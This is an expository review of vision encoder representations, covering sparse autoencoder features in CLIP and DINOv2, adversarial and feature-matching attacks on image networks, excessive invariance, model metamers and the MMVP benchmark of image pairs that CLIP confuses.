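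Most features barely moved. In CLIP-B/16, a base-sized version, 17,329 of 24,576 features counted as local on this measure. Ro and colleagues interpret the other 7,247, which shifted unpredictably, as whole-image features. These were mainly active on a few patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier research had found that such patches, often plain background, lose local detail and instead hold information about the whole image.

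Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes. The table gives their results for CLIP-B/16 and a larger version that takes 336×336-pixel images. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| CLIP version | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) | Depth error (lower is better) |
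|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.88 |
| B/16 | Whole-image | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.86 |
| B/16 | Local | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.95 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.81 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Whole-image | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.79 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.88 |

Segmentation clearly depends on the local features, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because the local group is larger, so removing it takes away more. For classification, the larger model does better when either group is removed than when both are kept. Each group alone therefore seems to hold enough information to name the main object, and one group may be easier for a linear probe to use than the mixture. In the depth test, the probe also received CLIP's summary vector, so removing the whole-image features from the patches did not remove all whole-image information.

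Features in CLIP-style models also differ in whether they respond to images, text or both. Training moves the vectors of images and their captions closer together, but the two types of vectors remain in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the features that responded to only images or only text, the gap closed without harming performance. This suggests that the model itself keeps apart the two kinds of information that the dictionary separated.

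### Do the usual scores measure meaning?

Most studies judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs vectors, how few features are active and how little its directions overlap. Chiaburu and colleagues compared such scores with a more direct test. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model describe each square. For five images that strongly activated a feature, a language model received these descriptions and the feature's activity in each square, then proposed what the feature responds to. It used that explanation to predict the feature's activity in ten new images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

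They applied this to 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and image collection. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The autoencoders reconstructed well in every combination, explaining 89 to 99% of the variation, but the average explanation score was only 0.02 to 0.43. Neither this score nor the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, correlated strongly with any of the other scores.

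Chiaburu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that interpretability scores correlate neither with one another nor with the explanation score. Three pairs of scores correlated strongly, though only one in the expected direction. Sparser autoencoders had more overlap in their dictionaries, while the linear representation hypothesis predicts less. That result mostly reflects differences between three types of autoencoder. The sparsest type had under 1% of its features active and a lot of overlap. The ReLU type had little overlap, but about half its features were active, so it is a weak test of a hypothesis that requires sparsity.

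The explanation score has weaknesses too. In the user study, 16 people did the same task for two features, branches and water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The verbal descriptions also lose visual detail, so a feature for a subtle texture might score badly because nobody described the texture. The score does measure something real, since shuffling the descriptions reduced it from 0.35 to about zero.

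Overlap may be a poor measure of quality for another reason. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that it matters only when features are active together:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is how often features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Wheels and water overlap by 0.8 in the earlier example. If they appear together in one image in a thousand, with an average product of 2, their interference is 0.8 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0016. Two features with the same average product that overlap by only 0.1 but appear together in half of all images have an interference of 0.1, more than sixty times as much.

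In autoencoders trained on a small language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that total overlap rose during training while interference measured this way fell from its peak. They saw similar patterns with images of handwritten digits but did not test a vision encoder. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between how much two directions overlap and how strongly they are active together, so overlap alone would be a poor guide to interference there as well. Overlap between features that rarely occur together may therefore do little harm on ordinary images, although it may still help an attacker.

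### Testing against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested learned features against concepts that people had annotated, such as the colours and patterns of birds or the objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they looked for the feature, or combination of up to three, whose activity best matched the annotations. They also used an image editor to change one thing in a picture, for example giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. If the matched features encode the pattern, those for "spotted" should switch on after the edit and those for "plain" should switch off.

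Trained autoencoders did clearly better on both tests than an untrained one or random activity, which scored near zero on the edited pictures. This is good evidence that the method finds real features. Several established scores, however, were not clearly better for trained autoencoders. The monosemanticity score hardly differed between trained and untrained ones, and a score for how well the features preserve each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained one. Scores that do not reflect training are unlikely to agree on which trained autoencoder is best, which may partly explain the disagreement Chiaburu and colleagues found.

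The best matches in CLIP still fell well short of linear probes trained on the annotations, so the representation holds more information about these concepts than the learned features separate out. But a probe needs labelled examples of every concept, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels and can find ones that nobody thought to look for. For example, Fel and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 for patches that are near a rabbit but not part of it, which people probably wouldn't have thought to label.

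Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features and found that larger ones were not always better. With Top-K autoencoders and bird photographs, features matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that happen to coincide with an annotation without encoding it. Other types of autoencoder were less affected, and the researchers recommend moderate sizes. They used vectors for whole images, so their results do not show that 32,000 directions are too many for DINOv2's patches, which are far more varied.

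## How can a barely visible change give an image another image's representation?

The experiments on features mostly used ordinary photographs, but an encoder can respond quite differently to an image whose pixels someone has adjusted using the encoder's gradients. Such adjustments can change the label a network outputs. They can also give a photograph of a car almost the same representation as a photograph of a dog, while a person still sees only the car.

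### Changing the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label $l$ to an image $x$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label, and the second condition keeps all $n$ pixel values in the normal range of 0 to 1. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised $c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$, whose second term falls as the network gives the label $l$ a higher probability. They tuned $c$ to find the smallest change that still produced the label $l$.

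For every image they tried, in every network they studied, Szegedy et al. found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square), or about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. AlexNet classified several unrelated photographs correctly before the change and as ostriches afterwards.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. In one small network for handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise almost twice as large caused no errors, and noise five times as large caused them on only 5% of the images.

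### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a weighted sum of many inputs is enough to produce this effect. If each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $\epsilon$, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum can shift by as much as $\epsilon m n$. For feature 2 of the toy encoder, the largest shift is 10 × ½ × 4 = 20, as found earlier.

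A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001 and each pixel value can change by 10 of 255 levels, which is about 0.0392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible shift is then

$$0.0392 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

To get it, one has to choose every sign, raising the pixel values that have positive weights and lowering those that have negative ones. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

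$$0.0392 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.015$$

Classifiers turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so raising one label's score by 5.9 multiplies its odds against any other label by about 365. Raising it by 0.015 multiplies those odds by only 1.015. The image changes that produce these two increases alter every pixel value by the same amount.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

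$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the network's training loss for the correct label $y$, and its gradient takes the place of the weights. Shifting each pixel value by one brightness level changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. On handwritten digits, a much larger step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a non-linear network to 89.4%. With the same step, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the problem does not require depth.

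Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the linear argument assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. It found that they lie on different pieces, and that a step in the gradient sign direction crosses more pieces than a random step does. This rules out exact linearity, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight.

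### Imitating a chosen photograph

A changed label is fairly weak evidence that the representation has changed much. The linear classifier at the end of a network gives the same label to a huge region of representation space, and a short step across the nearest border is enough to change it. If AlexNet labels an altered image of a bus as an ostrich, the image's representation might still be close to those of other buses and far from that of any real ostrich.

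Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, therefore set a harder task. They took a source photograph $x_s$ and a guide photograph $x_g$ of something else, then searched for an image that looks like the source but has the guide's representation:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|R_k(x) - R_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

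$R_k$ gives the activations at layer $k$, and $\|x - x_s\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. They usually set $\delta$ to 10 of 255 levels. The resulting image is a feature adversary. The first part of this objective is the same as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion, but a limit on how much each pixel can differ from the source photograph replaces their penalties.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its layer FC7, the last one before the class scores. Copying a representation exactly requires an attacker to set all 4,096 numbers in FC7 at once, whereas changing a label to a chosen one only requires raising that label's score above 999 others. But the attacker can adjust 154,587 pixel values in CaffeNet's input, about 38 for every number in the representation.

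Sabour and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10 levels. CaffeNet gave 95% of the resulting images the guide's label and none the source's, even though the objective did not use labels. For five other networks, including GoogLeNet and a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the share given the guide's label was 97 to 100%. No trace of the guide was visible in the altered photographs.

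At FC7, the distance from the altered image's representation to the guide's averaged 12% of the distance from the source's to the guide's. By the triangle inequality, the representation had therefore moved, on average, at least 88% of the distance between the source and the guide, which were unrelated photographs. With a limit of 5 levels, the remaining distance still fell to 32%, and with a limit of 25 levels it fell to 5%.

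A unit is one of the numbers in a layer, and it is active when it is above zero. Counts of active units show where in the network the change grows. The table takes the units that were active for either the source or the altered image and gives the share that were active for both.

| Layer | Feature adversaries (%) | Images altered only to change the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 78 | 94 |
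| Convolutional layer 3 | 60 | 85 |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 33 | 70 |
| FC7 | 12 | 39 |

After the first layer, the altered photograph still activates mostly the same units as the source. Each later layer processes the already altered output of the one before, and by FC7 few of the same units are active. Likewise, reconstructions of the altered images from lower layers look more like the source, and those from higher layers look more like the guide. The last column also shows that changing a label requires disturbing the representation much less than imitating a guide does.

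### Ordinary-looking representations

A representation could be close to the guide's and still be unlike those of real photographs. To test for this, Sabour and colleagues first compared the altered images' nearest neighbours with the guide's. In CaffeNet, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, not counting the guide itself, and 95% shared at least two. In GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

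Sabour and colleagues then looked at the shape of the region around the guide. Representations of real photographs fill only a small part of the space, and near any one of them they may lie roughly along a flat sheet with far fewer dimensions. To estimate this sheet, the researchers chose 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours at random, fitted a Gaussian distribution to them and centred it on the guide. They compared the likelihood of the altered image's representation under this distribution with those of the five remaining close neighbours and ten more distant ones. The altered images fitted well whether or not the guide was in the network's training set, so the effect isn't simply due to memorising the training photographs.

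A second test does not assume a flat sheet. From the altered image's representation $z$ and from the guide's representation $g$, one can draw lines to the same $k$ reference points $r_i$ and average the cosines of the angles between them:

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(r_i - z)\cdot(r_i - g)}{\|r_i - z\|\,\|r_i - g\|}$$

From a point far outside the neighbourhood, the reference points would all lie within a narrow range of directions, which would lower the score. The altered images again looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood.

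Both scores are highest at the guide itself, so a representation very close to the guide will almost inevitably score well. A comparison with images perturbed to change their label is more informative. The representations of those images fitted poorly even when Sabour and colleagues centred the distribution on each representation's own nearest neighbour. An image altered to change its label may therefore be detectable in principle from its odd representation, but a feature adversary's representation is much less odd.

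The imitation is largely specific to the network used in the search. When Sabour and colleagues gave the altered images to other networks, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually didn't give them the guide's label. Later sections discuss why errors carry over between networks.

### A linearised network and a random one

To find out whether the linear argument also explains feature adversaries, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source:

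$$R(x) \approx R(x_s) + J\,(x - x_s)$$

The matrix $J$ gives the response of each number in the representation to each pixel value, and so provides a linear approximation of the representation. The search was repeated using this approximation, with the same limit per pixel, and the real distance from each resulting image to the guide was then measured. At FC7, these images got no closer than 80% of the original distance, compared with 12% for the normal search.

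The unit counts suggest why. CaffeNet sets negative activations to zero, so its linear approximation changes whenever a unit switches on or off. By the end of a successful search, most of the active units at FC7 are different from those active for the source image, so an approximation computed at the source no longer describes the network. This is evidence against the linear argument as an explanation of feature adversaries, at least when the argument relies on a single approximation. A weaker version may still hold, because the normal search takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient as it goes, and each step could work by adding up thousands of tiny contributions.

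For the second control, Sabour and colleagues ran the same search on an untrained CaffeNet. Its random weights were either drawn from the distribution normally used to start its training or adjusted so that the weight vectors were at right angles to one another. The table gives the remaining distance to the guide as a fraction of the original distance.

| Layer | Budget (of 255 levels) | Trained | Random, at right angles | Random |
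|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| FC7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the search worked as well on the network with random orthogonal weights as on the trained one. The vulnerability therefore does not depend on what CaffeNet learned from ImageNet, and the architecture may be enough to cause it. There is little reason to expect images with nearby representations to have similar content in an untrained network, but training on 1,000 classes made the representation useful for recognition without making it harder to imitate. Other kinds of training might still help, and the section on adversarial training reports the same test on networks trained on perturbed images.

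The length of a representation only partly explains how hard it is to match. FC7 is short and easy to match, while convolutional layer 2 has 186,624 numbers, more than the image itself, and is hard to match. But the normalised output of that layer has only 43,264 numbers, and in the trained network the search got no closer to matching it. The search got closer at the next convolutional layer, although it has more numbers, 64,896. Depth seems to matter as well, which fits with the change growing from layer to layer.

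### Where the search failed

The method did not always work on small images. With LeNet, a small network, it succeeded for some handwritten digits and some of the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10. For others, Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger changes, until traces of the guide became visible. This may be partly because a digit image has only 784 pixels, so there are far fewer contributions to add up. Perturbations can change a digit's label, but the step of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used changes a pixel by about 64 of 255 brightness levels.

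The other failure involved a CaffeNet that was trained further to recognise photographic styles. The search could easily match this network's class scores but often stopped before getting close to the guide at FC7. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the extra training distorted the representation, so that Euclidean distance at FC7 was no longer a useful objective. If so, the search failed because of its objective rather than because the network resists such changes, and a different distance might have worked. They did not test this, and they list network depth, the size of the image area that affects each unit and the type of image as other possible factors.

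### Distance and content

Among ordinary photographs, images with nearby representations often have similar content, which is why people can use encoders for image search. Feature adversaries show that this pattern doesn't hold for all possible images. Almost any ImageNet photograph can be altered by at most 10 brightness levels so that its representation is close to that of almost any other photograph. Images with nearby representations can therefore have different content, and images that look the same can have distant representations, as the altered photograph and its original do.

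Researchers were using distances between network features to measure how similar two images look to people. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that this measure was clearly flawed if an invisible change could move an image into a different class. Sabour's experiments are much stronger evidence of the flaw, because by this measure the altered image can end up nearer to a chosen unrelated photograph than that photograph's closest real neighbours are.

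### Feature matching in current encoders

The same kind of attack also works on vision transformers, the architecture behind most current encoders, even though these encoders are far larger than CaffeNet and built differently. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows pictures of canoes, a ladybug, balloons, volleyballs and bell peppers that all have nearly the same representation as one image of sunglasses, and the classifier labels them as sunglasses. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) uses Sabour's squared distance with plain gradient descent and reports success in every case tried. In models that also encode text, the guide can be a sentence. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) describes how to make several copies of a picture that look identical to a person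 but each match a different text.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) came closer to a systematic test on current encoders in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. They wanted to sign an image's representation cryptographically, so that the signature would survive ordinary editing but nobody could transfer it to a different picture. This only works if attackers cannot make the representations of two different pictures match. The researchers compared each photograph with a heavily edited copy of itself and with an unrelated photograph, then used 20 gradient steps to push the representations of the matching pair apart and pull those of the unrelated pair together.

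Fairoze and colleagues measured the attack's effect by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random matching pair has a higher similarity than a random unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5. SSCD, an encoder for detecting copied images, scored 0.986 before the attack and 0.057 after an attack with a budget of only 4 levels. Unrelated photographs had a higher similarity than edited copies of the same photograph about 94% of the time. DINOv2 scored 0.990 without an attack and was noticeably more resistant, but they conclude that an attacker can efficiently break every encoder they tested. Because the attack pushed some pairs apart while pulling others together, the score does not measure how close the unrelated pairs came. A stronger attack might also have lowered the score further.

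Apple's NeuralHash, which uses an encoder to recognise known images of child sexual abuse, is a familiar example of the practical risk. Fairoze and colleagues recount that Apple put the encoder on users' devices in 2021, where attackers could examine it. Researchers soon showed how to alter an arbitrary image so that it matched a completely different one.

Other attacks on DINOv2 use no guide and only try to move an image's representation as far as possible from where it started. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls the model "extremely vulnerable" to these attacks. This is compatible with Fairoze's result, since an encoder can resist attacks better than its competitors and still resist them poorly. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cautions that cosine similarity can be a misleading measure of these attacks, because some encoders' representations are not centred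 on zero and the similarity of two images partly reflects a component that all images share. For those encoders, one has to subtract the average vector before the similarity means much.

An almost blank image can have a DINOv3 representation close to the average for a class of photographs. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started with a white canvas and repeatedly changed one randomly chosen colour value, keeping the change only if it raised the similarity between the image's representation and a target. This required only similarity scores, not gradients. For DINOv3, each target was the average representation of 50 photographs from one ImageNet class. After 50,000 attempts per target, about 0.6% of the values had changed, which looks like a few coloured dots. Yet in 85.8% of cases the image's representation was closer to its chosen target than to any of the other 999, and the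 median similarity was 0.637, slightly above the 0.610 for real photographs.

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave similar results with text targets. The canvas matched the right class description in 94.1% of cases, with 0.3% of its values changed. When Gupta and colleagues gradually blended a dotted canvas into a real photograph of the target class, the similarity often fell sharply before it recovered, so the dots are unlikely to be a faint version of the photograph's features. These experiments show that both encoders can represent a canvas close to a target it doesn't resemble, but they don't show that a small change to a natural photograph would have the same effect.

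In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered natural photographs to make encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, match them to a text naming a different class, limiting the change to 4, 16 or 64 levels. To test whether the images had gained anything recognisable, they used a separate classifier, ResNet-50, to measure how much the target's score rose relative to other labels, then subtracted the average rise for randomly chosen targets. For comparison, blending a photograph equally with a real picture of the target gave a rise of about 5.4 to 5.7.

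At 4 levels, ResNet-50's score for the target rose by an average of between 0.08 and 0.39 for all six encoders, four of which were versions of CLIP trained on perturbed images. Even at 64 levels, where the changes are easy to see, the average rise was only about 0.8 for standard CLIP, and SigLIP behaved similarly. In standard CLIP, the images that gained most in similarity to the text did not gain more in ResNet-50's score, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.00. A longer attack raised the highest similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but ResNet-50's scores for the target rose no further. Because ResNet-50 is itself a network, the test cannot establish what people would see, but it does show that a higher similarity score in CLIP is no evidence that the image has come to contain what the text describes.

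## When do images with different content get the same representation?

A feature adversary causes the encoder to make two errors at once. The encoder is too sensitive, because it separates the altered photograph from an original that looks the same. It is also too invariant, because it places the altered photograph next to a guide that looks nothing like it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that research had mostly studied the first error and neglected the second.

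Recognition requires some invariance, because a dog is still a dog when it turns its head or moves into the shade. Invariance becomes excessive when it covers changes that would lead a person to choose a different label. If $G(x)$ stands for a network's activations at some layer and $o(x)$ for the label a person would give, there is excessive invariance whenever two images satisfy

$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

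Whether an invariance is excessive therefore depends on the task. The toy encoder cannot distinguish a bright top from a bright bottom, but this does no harm if the labels only concern left and right.

High test accuracy does not rule out excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which each input is a point with 100 coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 or 10, and the classifier must tell which sphere the point is on. One classifier computes the point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates and compares the result with 5.5. It reached perfect accuracy, since leaving out one coordinate typically changes a distance of 10 to about 9.95. To be misclassified, a random point on the outer sphere would need a last coordinate with an absolute value above about 8.35, which practically never happens. But changing only the last coordinate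 can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the classifier's output stays the same.

### Keeping the class scores and replacing the rest

In an ordinary network, many layers discard information, so it is hard to work out which images share a given output. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network $F$ that discards nothing. It outputs as many numbers as the image contains, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, $z_s$, which alone determine the label. The remaining numbers, $z_n$, would total 149,528 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

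To test the classifier, they took the class scores from one image and all the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s^{(1)},\, z_n^{(2)}\big)$$

The classifier assigns the resulting image exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first image. Yet in the published examples, it looks like the second image, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. The same happened with handwritten digits.

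The network's unusual design is unlikely to be the cause. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to those of two standard networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152. They used gradient steps to change one image so that its class scores matched another's, with no limit on how much the pixels could change.

The unused numbers, $z_n$, contained nearly everything needed to identify a handwritten digit, even though they had no effect on the network's label. A separate classifier trained only on $z_n$ had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own class scores.

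### Why training leaves this information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For each image, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once that probability is close to 1 on the training images, the loss is close to zero, and using more evidence barely reduces it. If fur texture is enough to identify every dog in the training set, making the network's scores also depend on head shape lowers the loss very little.

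They express this with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the invertible network loses nothing, the information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Cross-entropy training increases the first part. The second part is what $z_n$ adds once the class scores are known, and it can be zero even if $z_n$ repeats everything in the scores. This repetition is harmless on ordinary images, but when someone combines one image's scores with another image's $z_n$, the two conflict and the classifier uses only the scores.

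The proposed remedy trains a second classifier, $q$, to predict the label from $z_n$, while training the main network to make it fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second pushes the network to move all evidence about the label out of $z_n$ and into the class scores. A further term encourages independence between $z_n$ and the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if $z_n$ contains no information about the label, either before or after the images are altered, the class scores retain all the label information in the altered images. The proof also assumes that combining $z_n$ with the class scores gives no more information about the label than the scores alone.

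After this training, replacing $z_n$ changed a digit's handwriting style but not which digit it was, and the test error was 0.38%. The error of a classifier trained on $z_n$ rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so $z_n$ still contained a good deal of label information, although Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of it.

In a harder test, every training image contained one extra pixel whose position revealed the digit, and the test images did not. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss, which is 22 percentage points lower. The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 points, but that figure also reflects a change of architecture, because it compares the new method with an ordinary ResNet, which had an error of 73.8%. The method relies on an invertible network, so it cannot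 simply be added to the training of an encoder like CLIP.

### Can people recognise a network's metamers?

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested networks' invariances against people's judgments. A model metamer is an image made to produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at some layer. They made each one by running Mahendran and Vedaldi's search from random noise for 24,000 gradient steps, but without the natural-image penalties, which can hide differences between a network's invariances and a person's.

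A metamer was kept only if the network gave it the same label as the original image and its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of randomly paired images match each other. A close match at one layer also produces a close match at every later layer.

The experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories and had about 20 participants each. Each participant saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 category icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised 88.8% of the natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

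People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the originals. Recognition fell with depth and was close to guessing at the last layers for all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on datasets larger than the usual ImageNet collection. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so they did not seem to see even a similar category in the images. Failure to find close matches is an unlikely explanation, because the metamers' activations usually had correlations close to 1 with the originals', and closer matches were not easier to recognise.

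Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own that the task does not require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that metamers become more recognisable when they have to match several networks at once.

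A metamer is only one of many images that share a representation, and a search that starts from noise may tend to find noisy ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats as nearly equivalent. At late layers of standard networks, these images were farther from the original than metamers were, yet other networks recognised them far more often. Feather's results therefore show that unrecognisable images can share a photograph's representation, but not that most images sharing it are unrecognisable.

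### Training changes that make metamers more recognisable

Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by matching different versions of one photograph, as the original DINO does. People's recognition of these networks' late-layer metamers was also close to chance. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not detectably improve people's recognition.

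Adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to raise its loss as much as possible within a size limit, helped much more. People recognised the resulting metamers significantly better for every adversarially trained network tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs.

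Robustness to perturbations does not seem to explain the improvement by itself. Across 26 networks, robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with people's recognition of final-layer metamers, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other had a first stage that imitated the visual cortex. The smoothed version's metamers were much more recognisable, especially at intermediate layers.

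Adversarial training can also make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true label but not the network's output. This can happen because adversarial training teaches the network to keep the same label for every perturbation up to a set size. If a perturbation within that limit turns one digit into another, the network is trained to give the wrong answer. Feather's search starts from noise and has no such limit, so both results can be true. Adversarial training may remove many invariances to noise-like patterns while adding invariance to small but meaningful changes.

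### Does it matter if metamers are unnatural?

A camera will almost certainly never produce a noise pattern with the same activations as a photograph of a dog. One objection to metamers is therefore that they show how a network responds to images it will never receive and was not trained to process as a person would. Some of Feather's results support this objection. Networks with more recognisable metamers were not reliably better at classifying unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, or images with common kinds of corruption. The correlations were −0.17 and −0.16, and neither was significant. How recognisable a network's metamers are is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail on images it is likely to receive.

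But attackers can produce unnatural images deliberately. In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) took 1,000 photographs and, for each one, adjusted a black image to match the photograph's encoder features, without using the rest of the system. The resulting images looked like noise, but two captioning systems gave them exactly the same caption as the original photograph in 74.0% and 81.0% of cases. A system that answers questions about images gave the same answer in 87.1% of cases, excluding questions it already answered that way for a black image. The attack also worked on an invertible network, which cannot give two different images exactly the same full output but can give them features close enough to produce the same result.

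CLIP gives very similar representations to some pairs of ordinary photographs that people can easily tell apart. The objection is much weaker because excessive invariance occurs in these photographs as well as in constructed images.

### Photographs that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a large collection of web images for visibly different images with similar representations. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The second condition excludes near-duplicates, since DINOv2 tends to preserve more visual detail. They then looked for the differences by eye and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 two-choice questions. A system gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random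 guessing scores 25% on average.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly on average. Even if each mistake had fallen in a different pair, they would have got about 91% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP as its encoder, got 24.7%. The tests date from late 2023, so the scores don't describe current chatbots. The pairs were also chosen because CLIP confuses them, so the scores don't measure how common such pairs are.

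Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds, including direction, number, position, colour and viewpoint. They then tested CLIP-style models on matching 135 pairs of images to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each kind. OpenAI's CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs and the best model matched 39.3%. A model with about 5 billion parameters reached only 33.3%, so size alone did not solve the problem. The results for each kind are very uncertain because a single pair changes the score by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting the kinds individually.

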